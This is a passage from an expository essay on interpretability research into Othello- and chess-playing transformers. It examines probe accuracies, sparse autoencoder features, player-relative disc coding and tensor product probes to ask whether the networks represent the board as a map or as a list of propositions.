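Garg then asked how much of the gap between this no-flip baseline and perfect accuracy the probes close. If the baseline's accuracy is *b* and the probe's is *p*, the share is (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). The formula uses 1 as the maximum because perfect accuracy is possible in Othello.

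| Labels | Probe | No-flip baseline | Probe accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | linear | 80% | 74% | none |
| Black/white/empty | nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine/theirs/empty | linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The linear probe with absolute labels does worse than the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 79.6%, somewhat better than Garg's, but they did not beat the baseline either.

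The 45% figure for nonlinear probes probably reflects the limits of Garg's probes more than those of the network. Garg trained them on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and treats the results as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' probes reached 98.3% accuracy, which would close more than 90% of the same gap.

With player-relative labels, a linear probe can recover most of the information about flips. Even if all its errors fell on occupied squares, it would identify 97% of the discs correctly, compared with 65% for the baseline. When Garg gave a linear probe the activation vector as well as the third summary, its accuracy rose from 81% to 99%, but with absolute labels adding the vector did not improve accuracy.

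Garg notes that a baseline with some rough way of estimating flips would score higher. Linear probes on the one-layer networks get about 90% of squares right, even though one layer is too few to work out a long series of captures one after another. If rules of thumb can achieve 90%, that is a fairer baseline for the full network than 81%. The rise to 99.5% in the later layers would still close about 95% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

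### Chess pieces

Karvonen gave each chess square its own linear probe with 13 possible classes. Because he used player-relative labels, he trained one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's, at every layer. He trained each set on 10,000 games that were not in the network's training data and tested it on 10,000 more. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one. For networks with random weights, the figures were 74.7% and 75.0%.

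Those baselines look high for a choice among 13 answers, but at least half of a chessboard is always empty. Karvonen also gives F1 scores for each kind of piece. An F1 score combines precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the random networks, the probes scored 0.82 for empty squares and between 0.47 and 0.68 for pieces. On the trained networks every score was at least 0.97, so the probes' accuracy did not depend on empty squares.

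Karvonen did not compare the chess probes with a summary of the moves, a comparison Garg later made for Othello. A natural summary would list the last piece to land on each square. Most of these can be read directly from the notation (Nf3 puts a knight on f3), so this summary might do much better than a random network. It would miss some things, such as which square the knight left.

The board decoded from the 8-layer network is most accurate at layer 6, while the 16-layer network reaches similar accuracy only at layer 12. Karvonen had thought it would be more efficient to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

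### Sixty-four separate answers

The D4 probe has its own weights, and its output doesn't depend on the E4 probe's, so the probes would produce 64 separate facts whether the network held a map or a list. Hazineh and colleagues trained all their probes together as one large table of weights, but each row still applied to one square and one state, so the result is much the same.

The pattern of mistakes might be more informative than their number. In the newest of these studies, Cao and colleagues found that linear probes were 99.4% accurate after the sixth layer and hardly changed after that. At that accuracy, there is about one wrong square in every two or three boards. If the mistakes were independent, about 68% of boards would be entirely correct (0.994⁶⁴). If the network sometimes got a whole run of discs wrong, more boards would be entirely correct, and the others would tend to have several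 wrong squares in a line. An average over squares cannot distinguish these cases. Even clustered errors would mainly be evidence about how the network updates the squares, because a procedure that works along lines could update either a list or a map.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests whether the network stores a square's state in more than one way. A choice among three states depends only on the differences between their scores, so two directions are enough to define a linear probe. Removing those two directions from the activation vectors, then training a new probe on what was left, reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 33%. (Always answering "empty" would normally score about 46%, so the 33% may be an average that gives the three states equal weight.) If the result is right, a linear probe can read the state of a square such as D4 only from those two directions,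 and cannot recover it from what the vector contains about the squares around it. That would fit either a map or a list of propositions.

### Features found without naming squares

Probes find what researchers train them to find. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to discover how a network divides up its information without deciding in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from its own stock of directions, called features:

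*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a fixed direction of length 1, each *f* is zero or positive, and *b* is a constant. The training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and, in the standard version, the sum of the *f*s, so that only a few features are active at once. The training uses no labels for the squares, so researchers afterwards look at the positions in which each feature is active and try to work out what it responds to.

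Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each game, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features. They compared the features with a list of facts about single squares. The list had 768 facts for chess, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece (counting colour) on each square, and 128 for Othello. It did not include the fact that a square is empty.

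The coverage score is the F1 score of the single feature that best predicts each fact, averaged over all the facts. For the reconstruction score, each feature is labelled with every fact that was true at least 95% of the time when the feature was active. The labels of all the active features are then used to fill in a board, and the score is that board's F1.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
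|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the features therefore contain most of the board, but a typical fact about one square has no dedicated feature. Suppose that three features each respond to a different arrangement of pieces that includes a white knight on f3, and that each is active in a different third of the positions with a white knight there. Each has perfect precision for "there is a white knight on f3" but a recall of one third, so its F1 score is 0.5. Coverage for this fact would also be 0.5, although the three features together would reconstruct it perfectly.

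According to Cao and colleagues, who used the same measures, the coverage score for Othello divides the total by 192 facts but scores only 128 of them, so no autoencoder can get more than 0.667. If the 0.52 was calculated this way, the corrected average is 0.78. The random network's score would rise from 0.27 to about 0.4, roughly what a feature that is always active would get. (The linear probes' 0.99 is above the 0.667 limit, so it must have been calculated differently.) Many facts about single squares in Othello therefore probably have a feature that matches them fairly well. The correction would make little difference in chess, where "empty" is only one of 13 states.

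The results also depend on the type of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on Othello-GPT, choosing versions in which roughly 220 of 8,192 features were active at a time. The autoencoders' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. If an autoencoder doesn't recover the board, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

#### Larger patterns

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, studied how features change from layer to layer by training autoencoders on an Othello network from ten random starting points. They took the 50 features that best predicted a square's state and counted which squares those features concerned. In the first layer these were mostly corners and edges. Layers 2 and 4 had more central squares, whose discs flip often. This order makes sense because corner discs never flip, so their colour depends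 only on who placed them.

Du and colleagues also found features in layers 2 to 4 that seemed to track whether a disc was stable, meaning that neither player could flip it for the rest of the game. Stability is a more abstract property than colour. But the features varied between the two runs they compared, and they acknowledge that the features may instead respond to arrangements of edge and corner discs. Their definition of stability is also too broad, because it counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, apparently even if the two have different colours, and such a disc can still be flipped.

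Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured how features change with depth on a 6 by 6 board. Zhang fitted a decision tree to each feature to predict when it is active from yes-or-no questions about the game. The trees matched 35.8% of the autoencoder features almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the sixth and last. For similar models that approximate each layer's multilayer perceptron, the share fell from 58.1% to 1.8%. The early features were mostly simple, while the later ones combined several conditions. Some of the fall may reflect Zhang's choice of questions, which could not adequately describe 13–20% of the features.

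Autoencoders are biased towards features for patterns of several squares, even if a network stores each square separately, so finding such features does not show that the network stores patterns instead of single squares. Suppose that D4, E4 and F4 are often mine at the same time, and that the network represents this by adding three vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. An autoencoder with one feature per square needs three active features, for a penalty of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The sum of the vectors has length √3, so a single feature that points along it can produce the same result with a penalty of about 1.73. If runs like this are common, training favours a feature for the whole run.

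The single-square features are more informative because the autoencoder is given no information about squares, and its training somewhat favours merging the features. They still appear far more in networks trained on the games than in random ones. This is moderate evidence that facts about single squares are real parts of the representation. It does not show whether "D4 is mine" and "D4 is theirs" share a part that stands for D4, since an autoencoder can have a separate feature for each. Nor does it favour lists over maps, because a board diagram also has one mark per square.

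### Empty squares and undecided colours

The early layers of Othello-GPT come close to marking a square as occupied while leaving its colour open. A representation that did this might seem to favour a list of propositions over a map, since "occupied" means "mine or theirs" and "or" is hard to express in a map.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network determines which squares are empty. This depends only on which moves have appeared, and attention heads in the first layer copy that information forward from earlier points in the game. For each of the 60 squares where a disc can be placed, Nanda and colleagues used the network's weights to calculate the vector that a head adds when someone has played there. They compared it with the square-state direction for "empty" by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.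 The average was −0.862, whereas the similarity of two random directions in a space this large would typically be within a few hundredths of zero. The direction for "empty" is therefore close to the opposite of the one for "has been played".

The network distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones very early. A linear probe makes this distinction with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% immediately after it. Accuracy on all three states (empty and the two disc colours) is only about 91% at the end of the first layer and doesn't reach 99% until the fifth. For a few layers, then, the network represents which squares are occupied but not yet the colour of every disc.

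Even at this stage, however, the model has some information about colour. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads in the first layer attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so information about who placed a disc arrives with the information that the square is occupied. Overall accuracy of 91% means that at least five discs in six already have the right colour, though some of the flips are missing.

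A map could show which squares are occupied even if it left their colours completely undecided. A board diagram could mark those squares with grey discs, just as a street map can show a building without showing whether it is a school or a church. "Occupied" is a disjunction of two states, black or white, but it is also a more general description of one square.

The coding of "empty" doesn't favour propositions either. Its direction is the opposite of the one for "has been played", but this opposition concerns only one property, so it is more limited than a language's "not", which can be attached to any sentence. The coding also resembles a paper map, where empty places are left blank, although in a list, any square left out can also count as empty. Chess is less simple because pieces leave squares, so a piece may have moved to f3 earlier without f3 being occupied now.

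Finding that the network tracks the link described earlier, in which D4 and E4 have either both flipped or both stayed as they were, would be better evidence for propositions. Probes for single squares cannot detect this link. If the probes for D4 and E4 each gave a 50% chance of "mine", the network might or might not be tracking it. A better test would be to train a linear probe on whether D4 and E4 hold discs of the same colour, at a layer where other probes cannot yet determine either colour. If this probe succeeded, the result would be hard to explain if the network represented only a board with some undecided discs.

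To illustrate colour changing separately from occupancy, Cao and colleagues took 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that left the disc alone. They plotted the probe's scores for that disc on two axes, one for occupied versus empty and one for mine versus theirs. The scores for the disc's colour differed by about 14 on average between the two moves, which is a very large difference once the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The plot confirms that the network registers the flip. The timing in the first layer is better evidence that the network handles occupancy and colour separately, because Cao and colleagues made the plot's axes by adding and subtracting the scores for the three states, which is possible with any probe of this kind.

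Karvonen's chess probes give the probability of a given piece being on each square, which he displays as heat maps. In one example, the probabilities almost rule out the black king being on White's side of the board but leave its exact square less certain. This looks like a map with blurred marks, though the blur could come from the probe as well as from the network. The 64 probabilities for the king also need not add up to 1, so nothing in the heat map represents the fact that there is exactly one black king.

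Some of what researchers have decoded would not appear on an ordinary board diagram. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped, and by the sixth layer the probes' F1 score was 0.97. A diagram could show this with a dot on each flipped disc. Karvonen and colleagues found a chess feature that is harder to draw. It is active when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces are. On its own, it means roughly that some rook threatens some queen, and a diagram cannot show that without putting both pieces on particular squares. The same activation vector also contains the position of every piece, so the feature could work like a caption under a diagram. The network would then represent at least one fact in a form that is not map-like, but its representation of the board could still be a map.

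## What the mine-versus-theirs coding shows

A linear probe can read Othello-GPT's board almost perfectly if researchers label the discs as mine or theirs, but can hardly read the discs at all if the labels are black or white. This contrast is good evidence about what the network encodes for each square, but weaker evidence about whether the squares form a map.

### Two ways to label a disc

Li and colleagues' linear probes failed and their nonlinear ones succeeded, which suggested that the network stored the board in a form that no weighted sum of its activations could recover. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler explanation. One clue was a neuron that responded to a pattern of black and white discs when one player was to move, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped when the other player was. So they relabelled the discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player to move, and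 trained new linear probes on the same network. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer in each study.

| | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 98.3% | not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | not tested | 99.5% |

Most of the probe's 75% accuracy comes from empty squares. At an average point in a game, about 47% of squares are empty, and probes identify nearly all of them. The other 28 percentage points come from the 53% of squares that hold a disc, so the probe gets the colour right for only about 53% of discs (28/53). This is little better than chance, and it puts the probe's overall accuracy below the 80% of Garg's no-flip baseline. With player-relative labels, the probe gets at least 99% of discs right.

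### Why the labels matter to a linear probe

Let *m* be 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player who moves next and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then *c* = *m* × *t*:

| To move | Disc | *t* | *m* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Black | theirs | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
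| White | mine | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the activation vector contains *m* and *t*, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour can only compute *am* + *bt* + *k* and predict "black" when the sum is positive. Correct predictions in both black cases require *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0. Adding these gives *k* > 0. Correct predictions in both white cases require −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *k* < 0, which add to give *k* < 0, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *k* satisfies all four conditions.

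If the four cases are equally common, some choices of the parameters get three discs in four right. But the usual training objective penalises confident mistakes so heavily that its best solution is to set *a*, *b* and *k* to zero and give each colour a probability of 50%. The probes on Othello-GPT do nearly this.

A nonlinear probe needs only two intermediate sums to compute the product:

*c* = max(0, *m* + *t*) + max(0, −*m* − *t*) − 1

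When *m* and *t* are equal, one of the two terms is 2 and the result is 1. When they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes may have done something like this, in which case they performed a small part of the computation themselves.

The same argument works in the other direction, since *m* = *c* × *t*. If the network had linearly encoded only absolute colour, the probes for mine and theirs would have failed instead. If it had encoded both, both kinds of probe would have succeeded. The comparison can therefore distinguish these cases, and it favours player-relative coding alone. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that removing a probe's directions leaves nothing for a retrained probe to detect, but a probe for mine and theirs could not have found a separate code for black and white, so the evidence against such a code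 is the 75% figure.

The difficulty disappears if the same player is always to move. When Black is to move, *c* = *m*, and when White is to move, *c* = −*m*. A probe trained only on odd-numbered or only on even-numbered moves can therefore recover either labelling equally well. In Othello-GPT, probes trained separately on the two groups learn nearly opposite directions for the same colour.

Researchers define "mine" in different ways. Hazineh and colleagues mean the colour about to play. Nanda and colleagues count black discs as mine at odd timesteps. Lee and colleagues use the same rule and explain that odd timesteps are Black's turn, but after the network has read an odd number of moves, White normally plays next. So "mine" could refer to the player who has just moved, depending on how one counts timesteps. Swapping the labels "mine" and "theirs" only swaps two rows of a probe's weights,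 so it does not affect accuracy. The odd-and-even rule does fail after a pass, because one player moves twice in a row and the rule then assigns discs to the wrong side.

Beckmann and Queloz take the probes' success to suggest that the network organises its information more cleanly than people had feared. That seems fair, though the organisation looks clean only under the right labels. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting preconceptions onto a network. In their example, a model of the physical world contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation. But Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural quantity for a model that computes gravitational forces.

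### One move under both labellings

Most discs change labels on every turn under player-relative coding, which can seem wasteful. Suppose Black opens with D3, which traps the white disc on D4 against the black one on D5.

| Square | Absolute, before | Absolute, after | Relative, before | Relative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | empty | black | empty | theirs |
| D4 | white | black | theirs | theirs |
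| D5 | black | black | mine | theirs |
| E4 | black | black | mine | theirs |
| E5 | white | white | theirs | mine |

Two squares change under absolute labels and four under relative ones. The disc on D4, which turns over, is the only one that keeps its relative label, because it was an opposing disc when Black was to move and is an opposing disc now that White is to move.

If there are *n* discs on the board and a move flips *k* of them, 1 + *k* absolute labels change and 1 + *n* − *k* relative ones do. With 30 discs and three flips, that is 4 changes against 28. Someone who kept a single board and corrected it after each move would do better with absolute labels, unless they could reverse every label at once.

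A transformer works out the position afresh at each point in the game, so it has to work out the state of all 64 squares whichever labels it uses, and it has no old labels to correct.

Relative labels also make it easier for the network to predict legal moves. As Hazineh and colleagues observe, the rule for legal moves depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. The 960 patterns that make a move legal, such as "F4 is empty, E4 and D4 are theirs and C4 is mine", apply to both players. With absolute labels, the network would need a black and a white version of each pattern, 1,920 in all, and would also have to check whose turn it was. This is a plausible reason for training to favour the relative coding, though it doesn't prove that this was the cause.

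### Attention heads that follow one player

The attention heads provide evidence that does not depend on how anyone labels a probe. Nanda and colleagues found heads that switch between attending to odd and even moves at every step, so each head attends to the moves of either the player whose turn it is or the opponent. A head that tracked Black's moves would instead attend to odd-numbered moves throughout the game.

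Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their own 8-layer network by the moves each head attends to. Each layer has eight heads, so one head is 12.5% of a layer.

| Layer | Follows my moves | Follows their moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 1% |
| 5 | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| 6 | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| 7 | 10% | 12% | 78% |
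| 8 | 0% | 26% | 73% |

The categories are rough, but in layers 3 and 4 practically every head attends to one player's moves. Such heads attend to moves from the whole game in the early layers and mainly to the most recent ones in later layers. In the last two layers, many heads instead attend to the first move or to one of the latest two. Heads that attend to one player's moves also appear in a single-layer network.

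These patterns show which moves a head draws on, but not what information it passes along. Tracking a player's moves is also different from tracking which discs that player owns, because the opponent may have flipped discs the player placed earlier. Still, the alternation is what one would expect if the network sorted moves by whose turn it is rather than by colour.

In the middle layers, there may be a further reason for heads to attend to only one player's moves. At move 20, a head in layer 4 can read what lower layers computed at earlier moves. "Mine" refers to the same player at moves 18 and 16 as at move 20, but to the other player at moves 19 and 17. A head that attends to only one of these groups can treat everything it reads the same way, either keeping the labels or swapping them. A head that attended to both equally would mix labels with opposite meanings.

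### Indexicals, egocentric maps and legends

"Mine" is an indexical, a word like "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it, where or when. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was his own. He had believed all along that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he thought "I am making a mess". Perry concluded that indexical beliefs guide action in a way that beliefs without indexicals cannot.

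The network's representation resembles a list of beliefs such as "this disc is mine" and "that one is theirs" in two respects. The direction for "D4 is mine" stays the same throughout the game but corresponds to a black disc on Black's turns and a white one on White's, just as "mine" has one meaning in English but refers to different people's property depending on who says it. The relative labels are also useful for choosing a move, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's.

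But Othello-GPT predicts both Black's and White's moves, so it isn't either player, and "I" has no one to refer to. "Belongs to the player to move" is a better translation of its label than "mine", and Lee and colleagues accordingly call the two kinds of disc "current" and "opponent". What the label refers to depends on the point in the game, so it is more like "now" than "I".

Even if the label is indexical, that doesn't make the representation a list, because maps can be indexical too. A shopping centre map may have a "you are here" sticker, and a satnav display turns so that the road ahead is at the top.

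The satnav shows an egocentric map, which locates places themselves relative to the viewer. Two people on opposite sides of an Othello board have different egocentric views of it. One sees D4 where the other sees E5. If the network's representation were egocentric, the element that stood for D4 on Black's turns would stand for E5 on White's. A linear probe for D4 trained on both players' turns would then confuse the two squares.

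The 99.6% accuracy rules this out, since those probes use one set of directions for the whole game. Lee and colleagues also reached 99% with a probe that has a single vector for each square, regardless of who is to move or what is on the square. They describe the network's perspective as egocentric, but only the disc labels are relative to the player to move, while a square such as D4 keeps the same identity throughout.

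A better comparison is an electoral map that shows the government's seats in red and the opposition's in blue. If the opposition takes office between elections, every colour changes, although each constituency keeps its party and its place on the map. The mapmaker could equally keep the colours and rewrite the legend so that red means the opposition. Othello-GPT's representation could be a map of this sort, with fixed places and a legend that depends on whose turn it is.

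The mine-versus-theirs coding is also compatible with a list. After a change of government, an alphabetical table of constituencies with "government" or "opposition" beside each name would change in the same way as a map coloured with those labels. On Casati and Varzi's theory, a map's colours work as predicates and its regions as names. The player-relative coding concerns the network's predicates, whereas a map differs from a list in how its names are related to one another.

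The coding shows which facts the network represents directly. A linear probe cannot read "D4 is black", but this fact follows from "D4 belongs to the player to move" and "Black is to move". The success of nonlinear probes shows that the activations contain enough information to infer the color of nearly every disc.

### Chess

The evidence that chess networks use player-relative coding is weaker than it may appear. Karvonen adopted the labels from the Othello work but used separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves, so the player to move is always the same within each set. On White's moves, "my knight" and "white knight" refer to the same pieces, so the probes would have been just as accurate with absolute labels. Their 99.6% accuracy shows that the network represents the pieces, but not which coding it uses.

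Karvonen and colleagues later wrote that linear probes on chess networks had worked with mine and theirs but not with white and black. They cite Karvonen's earlier paper, which reports no such comparison. Their own measurements could not settle the question either, because they used only activations from just before White's moves.

Their sparse autoencoders are more informative, since they are trained without labels. They found that the features they could interpret typically described the position from the mover's side, for example "my king is pinned" instead of "the white king is pinned". This supports relative coding, although they offer it as a general observation and don't say how many features fit the pattern.

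Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used absolute labels in chess. They trained 12-layer networks with 86 million parameters on games in UCI notation, and read the board from the last layer with one set of linear probes for both players' moves. They describe the accuracy as comparable to Karvonen's and sometimes higher, but it depends heavily on when they trained the probe. The table shows the results for networks trained to predict the next token. "Pieces" covers the squares that hold a piece or that the probe wrongly classifies as occupied.

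| Training games | When the probe was trained | All squares | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | after the network | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 16 million human | after the network | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| 10 million random | together with the network | 100% | 100% |
| 16 million human | together with the network | 100% | 99.99% |

When a network and a probe train together, the network can adapt its activations to the probe's labels. The near-perfect scores therefore show that a transformer can encode absolute colours linearly, not that it would do so unprompted. The adaptation cost almost nothing in legal play: the networks trained on human games made 99.85% legal moves without the probe and 99.83% with it. (Other tests by Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most of their networks make little use of the board that the probes read.)

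The probes trained afterwards are the fairer comparison with Karvonen's. Their accuracy of 97.0% is lower than his 99.6% on much the same human games, but they read the last layer, and in his networks probes were most accurate several layers earlier. More importantly, they correctly identify about 92% of pieces, whereas a probe that had to guess colours would get only about half right. Absolute labels work much better in chess than in Othello.

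Part of the reason may be that a chess piece's location gives away its colour. A pawn on e2 is almost always white, because a black pawn there would be one step from promotion. A probe can therefore add the direction for "my pawn on e2" to the one for "their pawn on e2" and treat the total as evidence for a white pawn, with no need to multiply anything by the turn. This should work less well in random games, where pieces wander, yet the probes still identify 88% of pieces there. (Pawns, which never move backwards, stay fairly predictable even in random games.)

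Another possible reason is that chess pieces never change colour. Whoever moved a piece to its current square still owns it, so a network could copy the colour forward along with the move. Chess networks may encode both absolute and relative colour, which would allow both kinds of linear probe to succeed. This could be tested directly by training one set of player-relative probes on both players' moves and comparing it with an absolute set on the same layer of the same network.

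In chess, even the squares might be player-relative. Karvonen and colleagues show a feature that is active for a knight on e2 in some positions and on e7 in others. They suggest that it represents an opposing knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. A representation built from such features would be fully egocentric, because the side of the player to move would always be at the same end of the board.

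A board that turns with the player would be more useful to a network in chess than in Othello. The two armies start at opposite ends and their pawns advance in opposite directions, so such a board would let one set of pawn rules serve both sides. But this evidence is a single feature among thousands, which Karvonen and colleagues interpreted by looking at the positions in which it was most active. Balogh and Jelasity's probes, which use fixed squares on both players' turns, would probably do much worse if their networks encoded only mirrored squares.

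Karvonen's two sets of probes could help show whether his networks represent a board that turns with the player or a fixed board with relative labels. If the board turns, the direction for "my knight on e2" on White's moves should resemble the direction for "my knight on e7" on Black's moves. If the board is fixed, it should instead resemble the direction for "my knight on e2" on Black's moves.

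## Whether the square directions are arranged like the board

In Othello-GPT, the square-state directions for neighbouring squares tend to be similar. If the network used arbitrary names for the squares, as a list of propositions can, the directions would show no trace of the board's layout. But some of the similarity comes from how researchers measure it, and the rest could have arisen without the network using it.

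### The bent grid

Li and colleagues were the first to check whether the square directions are arranged like the board. They treated each square's direction as a point in a 512-dimensional space, which gave 64 points. They plotted these using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out, and joined the points for neighbouring squares with lines. In trained networks, the lines form a bent but recognisable version of the board's grid. Kenneth Li's article for The Gradient, which shows the plot for nonlinear probes, compares it to a "draped cloth on a ball".

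The same procedure gives a jumbled grid for an untrained network. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. Such correlations are common in Othello because a player can only place a disc next to one already on the board. Their linear probes could barely detect disc colours, so the linear plots mostly show how the directions for "occupied" and "empty" are arranged.

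A probe can give two correlated squares similar directions even if the network's own vectors for them have nothing in common. Suppose that a network stores the states of two neighbouring squares, each 1 or −1, along two directions at right angles, and that random noise with the same variance as the signal blurs both. Suppose also that the two states have a correlation of 0.5. The best linear estimate of the first square then uses both directions, with weights in the ratio 7 to 2, because the neighbour's state is also evidence. For the second square, the ratio is 2 to 7. The cosine similarity of the two sets of weights is

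(7 × 2 + 2 × 7) / (7² + 2²) = 28/53 ≈ 0.53

Without noise, each probe would use only its own square's direction, and the similarity would be 0. An untrained network gives very noisy information about the board, so one would expect something like a jumbled grid.

Probes with player-relative labels are about 99% accurate on the trained network, so they should gain less from using evidence from neighbouring squares. If the use of such evidence fully explained the grid, the grid should be fainter with these probes. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the plot with them, in two dimensions, and found a clearer grid, in which rows and columns form roughly straight lines. This is some evidence that the arrangement is in the network's activations.

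Beckmann and Queloz base an "argument from isomorphism" on the plot. They write that a conventional program would store squares at arbitrary memory addresses, for example one at 1000 and its neighbour at 5000, and use separate rules to work out which squares are adjacent. (A program that stored the board as an array would be an exception.) Othello-GPT's directions could have been scattered in the same way, but they aren't. Beckmann and Queloz add that they have not tested whether the network relies on the arrangement, and that the untrained network's grid suggests that part of the arrangement may come from the method.

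PCA plots also make it hard to judge how strong the pattern is, because 64 points can vary in up to 63 dimensions and a plot shows only the two or three with the most spread.

### Tensor product probes

To measure the arrangement, Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has a separate vector for each square. It is based on tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to encode symbolic structures. Instead of learning 192 separate directions, the probe builds them from three components:

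- a square vector *r* for each of the 64 squares
- a state vector *f* for each of mine, theirs and empty
- a table of weights *M* that converts an activation vector into a small matrix *B*, called the binding matrix.

The square and state vectors are the same in every position, while *B* changes with the activation vector. The score for state *c* on square *s* is

score(*s*, *c*) = *r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀

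The score is computed by multiplying the square vector by the matrix, multiplying the result by the state vector entry by entry, and adding up the products. It is called bilinear because it is linear in each vector separately.

Suppose that all the vectors have only two entries. Let the state vectors be (1, 1) for mine, (−1, 1) for theirs and (0, −1) for empty, and let the square vectors be (1, 0) for C4 and (0, 1) for D4. If C4 is mine and D4 is theirs, the binding matrix adds up the product of each square vector with the vector for its state, which gives a first row of (1, 1) and a second row of (−1, 1). The probe then reads both squares correctly:

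| Square | Square vector | Vector times *B* | Mine | Theirs | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| D4 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| E4 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 |

The last row shows what happens when there are more squares than dimensions. The matrix contains nothing about E4, but the probe still gives a reading for it, a blend of the readings for C4 and D4. Because E4's vector is closer to D4's, the probe predicts "theirs".

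The main version of Lee and colleagues' tensor product probe uses square vectors with 52 entries and state vectors with two. It classifies about 99% of squares correctly, as linear probes do. Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same data and measured accuracies of 99.2% for the tensor product probe and 99.4% for the linear one.

The tensor product probe has 56,582 parameters, about 57.5% of the linear probe's 98,304. Much of this reduction does not come from shared structure, because a linear probe without the redundant third direction for each square would have only 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. The tensor product probe is 14% smaller than that.

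Lee and colleagues also checked whether any method of compression would do as well as the tensor product probe. They replaced the trained linear probe's 192 directions with the closest approximation built from fewer basic directions. With 80 basic directions, the compressed probe was about the same size as the tensor product probe but only 85% accurate. To reach 99%, it needed 120 basic directions and about 1.5 times as many parameters as the tensor product probe.

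They conclude that the tensor product probe has found more than ordinary redundancy, but the comparison favours that probe in two ways. It reads 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions of the activation vector, while the linear probe reads 80. It was also trained at its final size, whereas the linear probe was cut down after training. A linear probe trained from the start with 104 basic directions could represent anything the tensor product probe can, though it would need about 73,000 parameters.

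### Why 64 dimensions prove nothing

A tensor product probe has three components, which can be multiplied out to give one direction in activation space for each combination of square and state. Lee and colleagues compared these directions with those of separately trained linear probes. When the square vectors had 64 entries, the two sets were almost identical.

This had to be possible, whatever the network was like. If each square's vector has 64 entries, C4's can have a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, D4's can have a 1 in the second place, and so on. Each square then has its own row of the binding matrix, and *M* can store the linear probe's directions. Even a linear probe with random directions could be rewritten this way, so the match shows only that the 64-dimensional probe relabels the linear one, as Lee and colleagues explain.

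The same is true of a variant that treats rows and columns separately. It replaces the square vector with a row vector *u* and a column vector *v*, so that all eight squares in a row share an element, and it replaces the binding matrix with a three-dimensional block of numbers *T*:

score(row *i*, column *j*, state *c*) = Σ *T*ₐᵦₖ *u*ᵢₐ *v*ⱼᵦ *f*꜀ₖ

The sum runs over every entry of the three vectors. In the version that Lee and colleagues mainly use, the row and column vectors have eight entries each, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, enough for every square to still have its own, despite the resemblance to a map with coordinates. The learned row vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the first row's vector is no closer to the second's than to the eighth's.

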